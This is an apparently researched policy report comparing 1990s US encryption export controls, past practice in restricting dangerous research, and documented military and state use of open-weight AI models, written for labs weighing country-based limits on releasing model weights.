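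In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA) agreed to approve some products with keys of up to 40 bits for export more quickly. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. The same computer would have needed 65,536 (2^16) times as long, or about 5,500 years, for the 56-bit keys of the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES).

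The export rules had much the same effect as restricting the use of encryption inside the United States, which Congress never did. A company that wanted to sell stronger encryption at home than it could export had to make two editions. Netscape's web browser had 128-bit keys in the American edition and 40-bit keys in the international one. The American edition was hard enough to get that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the international one. Many other companies made only the weak edition because they earned more than half their revenue abroad, two editions cost more to maintain, and a stronger domestic edition showed foreign customers that they were getting a weaker product.

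### How PGP spread

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon appeared on download sites in Europe and Australia, and the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. The investigation ended without charges in early 1996, after about three years.

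In May 1994, while the investigation was still open, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published PGP 2.6 on a download site restricted to US users. In the announcement, Zimmermann (1994) described PGP as already the "worldwide de facto standard for email encryption". Later that month, mathew (1994), a programmer in Cambridge, England, announced an "unofficial international release" that could exchange messages with MIT's version. It was adapted from an older version of PGP that was already circulating. Foreigners could therefore communicate with users of the American program without anyone smuggling MIT's files out of the United States.

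PGP's source code could also be exported legally in print. The MIT Press published it as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it. Diffie and Landau suggest that the book explains why the case against Zimmermann collapsed, but this is a guess, because the grand jury gave no reasons. Under a later rule, the regulations explicitly covered encryption source code on a diskette or CD-ROM but not the same code in a printed book.

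In August 1997 the complete source code for PGP 5.0 appeared on the University of Oslo's website, after volunteers scanned it from printed pages. Sending the same code to Norway on a disk would have been illegal, but Farber (1997), in *Encryption detour discovered from PC week*, passed on a news report that nobody had broken American export law.

### A geofence in the regulations

To download PGP from MIT, a user had to read two licences, log in to a server, answer questions about export law and note the name of a hidden directory that held the files. The server also looked up the name of the user's computer. According to a mailing-list message from Jeffrey Schiller, who ran the site in his spare time, the name had to end in .edu, .com, .mil, .gov, .us or .ca, or be on a list of exceptions (Schiller, 1996).

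A domain name is a poor guide to location. A company in Singapore could pass by registering a .com name and lying in answer to the questions. Customers of a New Jersey internet provider whose name ended in .net could not get in until Schiller added the provider to the list, and he was receiving about 20 requests a day for such additions. If the server could not find a name for someone's computer, Schiller had to email that person a copy, which he was usually too busy to do.

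Some download conditions also depended on nationality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, opposed the controls but had to follow them. Its *PGP 2.5 available from Electronic Frontier Foundation ftp site* (1994) offered the program only to American and Canadian nationals who lived in one of those countries and connected from there. The Chinese student in Toronto would have been ineligible on nationality alone. Schiller's *PGPfone Distribution Authorization Form for Canada* required Canadians who wanted MIT's program for encrypting voice calls to be citizens, and to use it in Canada or bring it back to the United States.

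In December 1996 the Commerce Department wrote a similar procedure into the EAR. Under the new rule, putting encryption software on a website accessible from abroad counted as exporting it unless the publisher took "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer" (Federal Register, 1996). The server had to check that the address of every computer requesting the file was in the United States, and tell the user that the software was subject to export controls. The user then had to confirm that they understood this and knew that nobody who received the software could export it without a licence. Publishers could use other precautions if the government approved them in writing.

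These steps did more to protect the publisher than to stop the program from spreading abroad. If a university followed them and an American user then emailed the program to a friend in Oslo, the user had made the illegal export and the university had a good defence. Meta has a similar defence when Europeans ignore its licence.

Some people who applied such restrictions did not think they worked. *NOT FOR EXPORT*, a notice for an American download site, asked foreigners not to take the encryption software but said that this "makes no difference to the actual distribution of encryption software". According to the notice, it would only slightly inconvenience people who might otherwise have used the site.

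The geofence kept honest foreigners off American servers and may have delayed some of them in getting the software. Nobody can tell how many, because a server's record of refused requests doesn't show who got a copy elsewhere. For PGP the delay cannot have been long, since foreign sites already offered it. In January 2000 the government stopped requiring address checks for publicly available encryption source code. Publishers only had to tell officials where the code was, and that notice is now required only for non-standard cryptography.

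Part of the geofence survives for certain commercial encryption products. BIS's *Export of encryption source code and object code software* (section 734.17 of the EAR) still requires sellers to check addresses, give notice and obtain an acknowledgement. But the server now checks whether a computer outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom has a foreign government address, such as one containing ".gouv" or ".mil", and users must confirm that the software is not for a government. The rule now screens users by government affiliation instead of location. This makes access easier for a student in Toronto, but a military institute in Beijing can also get the software if one of its engineers connects from home and lies on the form.

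### From 1996 to 2000

The 1996 rule was part of a larger reorganisation. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all encryption from the Munitions List except items designed or adapted for military use, and the Commerce Department took over the rest. Exporters still needed a licence for every country except Canada unless an exception applied. Unlike with other goods, Commerce did not have to consider whether comparable products were available abroad. President Clinton had declared that exports could do harm even if they were. He added that officials could not discuss the evidence about those foreign products in public or in court without revealing secrets, so outsiders could not test the government's main claim.

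The Commerce Department allowed companies to export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a feature that would let officials with legal authority read messages without the user's knowledge. In 1998 the government dropped this condition and allowed 56-bit exports to almost every country after a single review.

It also allowed stronger products for selected kinds of customer. Denning and Baugh (1999) set out the rules in a guide for exporters. A bank in an approved country could receive encryption of any strength to communicate with its customers, but the customers could not use it to write to each other. A civilian hospital there could have it for medical business, but a military hospital could not. Exporters had to report the hospitals' names and addresses to the government.

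These rules matched the government's worries better than a list of countries did, and companies could follow them because they knew who their customers were. The rules would have been useless for PGP, because someone who posts a program for anyone to download does not know who will use it.

In September 1999 the US government announced that companies could export encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to private users everywhere except seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that foreigners employed by American firms would no longer need an export licence to work on encryption. The detailed rules followed in January 2000. Later that year the European Union dropped most controls on trade with its close partners, and the United States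 responded with similar concessions.

Diffie and Landau give several reasons why the US government relaxed the controls. Online commerce needed encryption, and a bill to loosen the rules had already passed five House committees when the government announced its own change. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but export rules kept that software too weak for their needs. Open source software also made the policy harder to apply, because the rules were written for finished products from identifiable companies. If an American open source operating system was exported without encryption, programmers abroad could add it.

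### What Bernstein and Junger decided

Court cases added to the pressure but settled less than people often suppose. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption system he had devised. He sued in 1995, arguing that the government could not require him to get a licence to speak. A federal district court agreed that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

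In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that decision two to one. The majority found that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, faced no firm deadlines and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The dissenting judge argued that most people use source code to protect their communications, not to express ideas, so the rules mainly regulated conduct.

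That ruling is no longer law, so a lab can use the panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it. In September 1999 the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. After the rules changed in January 2000, the court sent the case back to the panel. The government told Bernstein that he could now post his code, and in 2003 a judge dismissed what remained of the case because Bernstein faced no concrete threat.

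Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a more lasting success. The Commerce Department had told him he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to post the programs online. He lost in the district court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The appeals court did not strike down the export rules. It sent the case back and said that a court could consider what the code did when weighing the government's interest, but that the government would have to show that "the recited harms are real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule would reduce them.

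Philip Karn's case had the opposite outcome. The State Department let him export a book of encryption code but not a diskette with the same code. Karn argued that the algorithms were already widely available abroad, but a federal district court in Washington declined to weigh that argument because it regarded the question as one of foreign policy. A lab might fight a licence requirement for weights by pointing to comparable Chinese models. Junger supports that argument, but a judge who followed Karn might refuse to hear it.

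### What foreigners could already buy

By the late 1990s, many encryption products were made outside the United States. The best-known count is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University. In June 1999 it identified 805 foreign products from 35 countries, 149 more than an earlier version had found in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The countries also included Russia and Iran.

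The researchers started with the earlier survey's database, then posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. The lists included Cypherpunks, whose members cared a great deal about privacy, so many respondents probably wanted the total to be high. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobbying group, paid for part of the work. Two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, a security company that had bought Zimmermann's business and stood to gain from looser rules.

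Officials could check the report's count because it listed the products by name, and the search probably missed some. The total is harder to interpret. At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used algorithms that the researchers classed as strong, and many of the others used DES. The database recorded each product's maker, type and algorithm, but not how many people used it. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had been more sceptical, finding that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be less secure than advertised.

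Because of the export controls, German banks could not get browsers with strong encryption from Netscape or Microsoft, so they bought the encryption from Brokat, a new German firm, instead. Within about four years, Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software, according to a committee that advised the Commerce Department. Encryption brought in a tenth of Brokat's revenue or less, so American companies had lost sales of much more than encryption.

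The American government tried to close off foreign supply. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but each member decided for itself how to apply the agreement. Then reports that American intelligence was intercepting European business communications gave European governments a reason to want strong encryption at home, and these governments soon began to move away from the American policy.

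### The case that the controls worked

The best argument for the controls concerns the many people who would encrypt their messages only if their software did it for them. An intelligence agency intercepts huge numbers of messages and has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record each one. If few people use encryption, the agency can read almost everything, and the encrypted messages stand out. If many people use it, even with 40-bit keys, the agency can no longer sort the traffic quickly enough. It can tolerate a few thousand PGP users as long as browsers, email programs and telephones don't encrypt everyone's messages by default.

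Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, accept much of this. They judge that the policy prevented widespread use of cryptography for forty of its fifty years. They say encryption still protected only a minuscule share of the world's communications at the turn of the century. The 1996 government study also found that the rules might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Because those companies dominated the market, users around the world got the same weak settings.

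It is uncertain how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was also difficult to build into communications systems, and few people gained much from it until most others had it too. Most web traffic remained unencrypted for more than a decade after the rules changed in 2000, so export law can't have been the only obstacle. The controls probably did slow the default use of strong encryption, especially in the 1990s, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say what the agencies learned as a result.

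The weak encryption permitted for export exposed ordinary users to criminals and foreign intelligence services. In 1996 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen members had security clearances, so officials could not easily dismiss its conclusion by citing secret evidence.

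The export controls also left some web traffic open to an attack called FREAK, which researchers disclosed in March 2015. Many web servers still supported export-grade encryption so that they could communicate with browsers from the 1990s. An attacker who could alter traffic between a browser and one of these servers asked the server for a 512-bit export-grade key. (These keys work differently from the 40-bit keys described above and have to be much longer to be equally secure.) Because of a programming error, many modern browsers accepted the weak key even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could then break it within hours on rented computers and read the traffic.

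In May researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself rather than a programming error in the browser. Many servers used the same large prime number, so an attacker could do most of the computation once and then attack many connections quickly. Both attacks threatened Americans as well as foreigners, fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring companies to weaken the encryption they exported.

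### From code to weights

Model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, and as hard to withdraw once released. MIT's experience suggests that a geofence on weights would give the lab a legal defence, but staff would spend time dealing with people it wrongly blocked, and a foreign site would soon have the file.

The printed-book route would not work for weights. At two characters per parameter and 3,000 characters per page, a model with 754 billion parameters would fill about 500 million pages. PGP's source code, by contrast, was short enough to print and clear enough for a programmer to read and improve. A rule that controlled disks but not paper would therefore be less absurd for weights than it was for source code.

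The foreign supply of AI models is similar to that of encryption for now, but it could become very different. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, which is why the 1999 survey found 512 companies making or distributing such products in at least 67 countries. Few companies have the chips to train a large model, so few could replace an American model that a lab withheld. An agreement among a few governments might therefore restrict large models much more effectively than the Wassenaar Arrangement restricted encryption. But it would have to include China, and even then it would not keep Chinese models from the institute in Beijing.

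The lesson of FREAK and Logjam applies less to model weights. Browsers and servers have to agree on a method of encryption, so a weak option left in for foreigners could endanger everyone. Models run without any such agreement, so a lab that published a weaker model abroad would not normally make its stronger model at home less secure.

The most important difference between encryption and AI models is that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A criminal can use it to hide but not to break into a hospital's computers, whereas a model that finds and exploits software flaws might help with that. When another foreigner got PGP, American intelligence usually lost access only to that person's messages. Because a hostile group with a powerful model could injure many people, the case for trying to keep the model from them is stronger, even if controls would only delay them.

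The encryption controls worked best on people who used whatever encryption came with their software, but a military institute looking for an AI model is more like the people who sought out PGP.

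## How have researchers decided who may see dangerous findings?

Researchers who feared misuse of a finding have usually either withheld it from almost everyone or published it for everyone. They have seldom restricted it by country, even when they were worried about a particular foreign government. Governments have done so more often, mostly with unpublished material. The clearest recent case is from December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and had told the US government first.

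### Cryptography papers

Export rules on encryption products left open what academics could publish about making and breaking ciphers. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how this led to a dispute with the NSA. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, planned a symposium with several papers on new encryption methods. An NSA employee, who gave only a home address, wrote to warn the society that presenting the papers might break arms export law. The IEEE went ahead. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them, and the government took no action. The NSA's director later said the employee had written the letter on personal initiative.

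In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date, and withdrew the order within months after protests.

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, then set up a study group of nine people, including the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of papers and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearance and couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. It proposed instead that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals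 could ignore the process. Davida, a member of the group, voted against the plan and warned that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, both of which it resolved with the authors. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found the scheme still running after about fifteen years, with few changes requested and no lasting chilling effect on academic research. That is a good record for a voluntary system, but it can't show whether the review kept anything important from a foreign government. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and it disliked that journals received manuscripts at the same time as its own reviewers.

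The NSA feared that foreign governments might adopt ciphers it couldn't break or notice flaws in the ones they had. But it asked authors to change papers before publication, so the changes affected American readers as well as foreign ones. The scheme also depended on unusual conditions. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen cryptographers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a single agency had the expertise to judge the papers. No agency is in that position with the public models on Hugging Face.

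### Secret or open

Also in 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel studied how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. It found that a great deal was getting there, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication. President Reagan's government adopted that view in its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), also known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work, and the agency paying for it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

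Classification depends partly on country, because the United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. But classification also keeps a result from nearly all Americans. The directive therefore leaves little room for a university to publish a result at home while trying to keep it from Soviet readers.

NSDD-189 covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it doesn't protect AI developers like Meta or volunteer collectives. It also allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treated those words as a loophole, because a memorandum sent with the directive reminded agencies that they could still use other laws to control unclassified information. Those laws could include export law.

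The Defense Department reaffirmed the directive in 2010, but according to the National Academies, a newer category called "controlled unclassified information" has made it less clear which research is secret and which is open. Congress has also begun to regulate researchers' choice of partners. AAU, an association of American universities, reports that the Defense Department is no longer allowed to fund universities that do fundamental research with listed foreign entities. This rule limits who may take part in the research, but anyone may still read the published results.

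A university lab that excluded some nationalities could lose the protection given to fundamental research. Stanford tells its researchers that work with limits on foreign nationals' access doesn't count as fundamental research. The directive doesn't mention foreign nationals, but its definition of fundamental research, like the EAR's, depends on broad sharing. On Stanford's reading, a group that barred Chinese nationals from its model might no longer be free to discuss unfinished work with other foreign colleagues.

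### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams sent papers to *Science* and *Nature* on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one in Wisconsin, and the American government funded both. Both teams had produced versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals that flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. Classifying the research would have done little good by then, because the experiments were finished, one laboratory was in the Netherlands, and Fouchier had already described the results at a conference.

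That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. It also proposed that the government arrange for scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to see the full versions, whatever country they came from. The board had no power to enforce this, and the journals' editors would cooperate only if there was a workable way to share the details.

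Nobody set up a system for sharing the full papers with approved readers only. Someone would have had to hold the papers, decide who qualified, and stop readers from passing them on. Flu experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 didn't think this could be arranged in time, and they favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. American officials might also have revived a dispute with Indonesia over virus samples if they had decided which Indonesian scientists could read the results. Flu researchers depend on samples from countries where people catch H5N1, and Indonesia had stopped sharing its samples in 2007 because it feared it couldn't afford the vaccines that others made from them. American export rules could have made sharing the results harder still, since details left out of a published paper may become controlled technology.

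In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six for publishing Fouchier's. Members had heard that the results were less useful for doing harm than they had feared, and that the work might help health officials recognise dangerous strains. Both papers were published in full by June.

In this affair, only the Dutch government made sharing the findings depend on where they were going. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the revised paper to *Science*, in Washington, because European dual-use rules apply to technology leaving the European Union. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, argued in court that basic research needed no licence, and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural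 grounds without deciding whether the licence had been necessary.

The Dutch government couldn't use the licence to choose which countries' readers saw the paper, and a licence to publish weights has the same limit. The government could have refused the licence and perhaps kept the paper from everybody, but once it granted it, anyone could read the paper.

### Biological data and biological models

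American policy on dangerous biology now mainly regulates experiments and their funding. Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. An executive order of May 2025 ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. The order restricts grants by country, but it doesn't restrict who may read the results. AIP's *The Week of August 24, 2026* (2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has since released a draft biosafety policy that would strengthen oversight by university committees.

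Country matters much more for information that stays unpublished. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that the EAR control proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins. The deemed export rule applies even when colleagues share this information within one San Francisco office. Some of it can be shared without a licence with nationals of the 43 members of the Australia Group, countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons, but sharing it with a Chinese colleague would require one. The State Department's stricter rules, on agents designed or modified for military use, make no such exception, even for Britons and Canadians.

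These rules can hinder safety work. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the best testers are foreign. A licence may take a month or more, while companies try to finish the tests in weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that companies will respond by using only American testers or by testing less. But they think the rules also give companies a reason to test carefully, because companies will be afraid of illegally exporting dangerous information through their models.

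Databases differ in who may use them. GISAID, the main collection of influenza sequences, asks users to identify themselves and promise not to share data with people who haven't signed up, largely so that the scientists who contribute get credit. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper on how AI tools could evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The researchers placed the sensitive data with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which considers who each applicant is, where they work and what they want the data for. This is close to what the flu board had wanted in 2011, and it was easier to set up because the researchers and the journal agreed on it before publication.

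The NIH uses a country rule for a different kind of data, its controlled-access databases, which hold mostly human genetic and health records. Since April 2025, it has refused access to institutions located in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Because the rule depends on where the institution is, it excludes a military institute in Beijing and every cancer hospital in China, but not a Chinese doctoral student at a university in Toronto. The NIH can apply this rule because researchers already have to request access through an institution and sign an agreement.

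Some developers of biological models have left dangerous material out before training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the weights of its genome model Evo 2 for anyone to download, but the training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The exclusion weakened the model for everyone who studies those viruses, including vaccine researchers. The protection is also incomplete, because a skilled user with suitable data can train the published model further.

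### GPT-2

In the best-known attempt to hold back a language model, OpenAI did not distinguish between countries. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried that people would use the model to produce spam and false news, so it first published only a version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime it shared the larger versions with a few research groups studying misuse and bias.

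In August, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, two Brown University graduates published a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have given people time to prepare, and the episode can't show which. It does show that a staged release can limit access only until someone else publishes an equivalent model, and that OpenAI could choose who got early access based on what they were studying.

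### The NeurIPS dispute

The AI research community's sharpest recent argument about restrictions by country was over a rule on authors. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, released its 2026 handbook on March 23 with a link to a US Treasury search tool for sanctioned organisations. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that the tool covered more restrictions than the conference had to follow. Earlier rules had excluded only Specially Designated Nationals (people and organisations on the Treasury's strictest list), but the new wording appeared to exclude researchers at any institution under American sanctions.

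Some researchers refused to review papers. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation for technology professionals, stopped accepting applications to fund travel to the conference, Baptista reported for Reuters. Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that the association accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". On March 27, four days after the handbook came out, the organisers reversed the rule. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers.

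The narrower ban remains because, as NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* explains, American law forbids the conference to provide services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to anyone on the strict list. Governments have changed how they interpret such rules. In 2004 the US Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba.

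Nobody in this dispute claimed that the papers were dangerous. NeurIPS papers are free to read online, so the broader rule would have stopped a sanctioned institute from submitting papers but not from studying everyone else's. That is a backwards way to keep knowledge from an adversary, because the conference would have lost some of its papers while the adversary's scientists would have lost mainly recognition and useful criticism.

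The potential loss was large because researchers in China produce so much of the field's work. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that authors based in China wrote 40% of the roughly 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025. Only some of them work at sanctioned institutions, but the federation's reaction suggests that a rule aimed at a few can drive away many others. For models with a high risk of misuse, the ethics code in the NeurIPS handbook recommends safeguards such as making users accept a code of conduct, but it doesn't mention excluding countries.

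### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found with AI, on some of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack would require a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, so other cryptographers could examine the work without putting anyone at risk. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. This time, the companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

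Others learned of the discovery later and in less detail. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of sensitive American networks to move to newer encryption standards faster, citing private disclosures by AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies supported the call. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. He wouldn't identify the algorithms, and referred questions about who had found the weaknesses to the NSA.

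So the order of disclosure depended partly on jurisdiction. The companies went to their own government, which told a close ally. Their joint statement mentions no other government, although banks in Germany or India may well rely on the same algorithms. But the companies didn't publish the method to Americans either. And the remedy is available everywhere, because the newer encryption standards are public and a bank in any country can adopt them without knowing how the attack works. (They can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.)

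Foreigners still have some reason to be uneasy about who heard of the findings first. The NSA breaks foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and around 1980 it worried that open research would alert other governments to flaws in their own ciphers. It could use an unpublished attack until everyone has upgraded. There is no public evidence that it has used these findings that way, and by urging people to upgrade quickly, it is reducing the time it would have to do so.

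The government may have gone beyond controlling disclosure. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). A second report also describes a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every lab complied (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The NSA has since disputed these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

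Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, objects to slowing the research but accepts that researchers should give defenders time before revealing an attack on systems in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the question, but the discoveries support her view. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third group elsewhere could do the same.

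### From a withheld method to a weight file

In most of these cases, the people in charge decided what to publish, when to publish it, or which specialists would see it first. They restricted access by country when a government required it, or when an institution still held the material and could check each recipient, as with the NIH's databases and unpublished information on pathogens. None of them tried to publish a finding to most of the world while keeping it from the rest. The record is probably skewed, because an agreement between allies that kept a finding secret might never become public.

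A lab deciding whether to restrict its weights faces the same problems with leaks and vetting, but on a much larger scale. Perhaps a few hundred specialists had a professional use for the details left out of the flu papers, while a popular model has millions of potential users, most of whom want it for purposes unrelated to the danger.

Redaction works much better for papers than for model weights, although readers of a shortened flu paper would still have learned the most important fact, that the virus could gain the ability to spread between mammals. Nobody can reliably cut the dangerous part out of a finished weight file and leave the rest working. A lab can remove material from the training data, as the Arc Institute did, or publish a smaller model first, as OpenAI did, but in both cases legitimate users also get a worse model.

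A dangerous method is also harder to use than a model's weights. Someone with the full flu papers would still have needed a laboratory, virus samples and years of training, whereas someone with a model's weights needs suitable computers and gets part of the skill from the model. This is a reason to be more careful with the weights of a truly dangerous model than with most papers.

On the other hand, weights are easier to keep secret before release than mathematical findings. A mathematician who hears that a certain cipher has a weakness knows where to look, and a colleague can give away a method in conversation. A model with 754 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and no hint will let a rival work out those parameters. The rival has to steal the file or train another model, which today costs far more than the $50,000 that was enough to match GPT-2.

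The reason for withholding a finding usually expires. The companies could safely publish their attacks on today's cryptography once nearly everyone has switched to the new standards, and a lab whose model finds software flaws could hold back the weights while maintainers fix the flaws it has found. During that time, the lab would have good reason to choose its first recipients by what they can repair, wherever they live, so a maintainer in Shanghai whose code runs in American hospitals would be among the first.

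## Have states used open-weight models that conditions would have denied them?

States have used open-weight models for military research and hacking, but there is no well-documented case in which a country-based condition would clearly have denied them the model. Chinese military researchers adapted one of Meta's Llama models although its licence forbade military use. Chinese military units have since asked suppliers for systems built on Chinese models, which no American lab can withhold. Hackers whom Ukraine links to Russian military intelligence used a Chinese model hosted on an American company's servers, and their malware ran on computers in Ukraine.

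### The documented cases

The table lists the main cases. PLA stands for the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.

| Model and origin | User | Use | Demonstrated benefit | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (Meta, United States) | Researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of them under the PLA | ChatBIT, a prototype chatbot for intelligence work (2024) | The researchers claimed about 90% of GPT-4's performance but gave no test method | Strong that they built it; none that anyone used it in the field |
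| DeepSeek models (China) | PLA units | Requests for a cyber training range and propaganda systems (2025) | None shown | Strong for demand, weak for delivery |
| A DeepSeek model (China) | Norinco, a state-owned arms maker | The P60, a self-driving military vehicle (2025) | None that can be traced to the model | Mainly official publicity |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models (China) | Chinese military institutions | Papers and patents on drones, robot dogs and battle planning | None shown | Fair for research, weak for use |
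| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Alibaba, China) | Hackers whom Ukraine links to Russian military intelligence | LAMEHUG, malware sent to Ukrainian officials (2025) | The model wrote commands that collected information from infected computers | Strong for the use, moderate for who was behind it |

Nobody seems to have published a comparable case from 2026 that ties a Russian, Iranian or North Korean service to a particular open-weight model. Such cases may still exist, because a group that runs a model on its own machines leaves no record with the developer. The public cases come from users who published their work, advertised for suppliers or got caught.

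### What the users gained

ChatBIT is the only case in the table that involves an American model. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported on it for Reuters, drawing on a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. According to The Japan Times (2024), the researchers wanted a tool to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions. They trained Llama 2 further on 100,000 records of military conversations, according to the news site The Decoder.

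ChatBIT was a prototype, and publishing it doesn't show that anyone deployed it as a weapon. Tom's Hardware points out that the researchers didn't explain how they had compared ChatBIT with GPT-4 or say whether anyone had used ChatBIT in the field. They had also chosen an old and fairly small model. Meta had published the stronger Llama 3 two months before their paper came out, so a lack of access to American weights probably didn't limit them.

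Most of the evidence on DeepSeek comes from tenders, which are public notices inviting companies to bid for military contracts. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) concludes from such documents that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek and other Chinese systems. It reports that PLA experts hope to build DeepSeek into the whole chain from surveillance to command. Cheung analysed several hundred tenders from six months of 2025. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters also looked at procurement notices and patents but couldn't verify all of Cheung's tenders. Reuters' own count was smaller, at about a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organisations that mentioned DeepSeek that year, according to Taiwan News.

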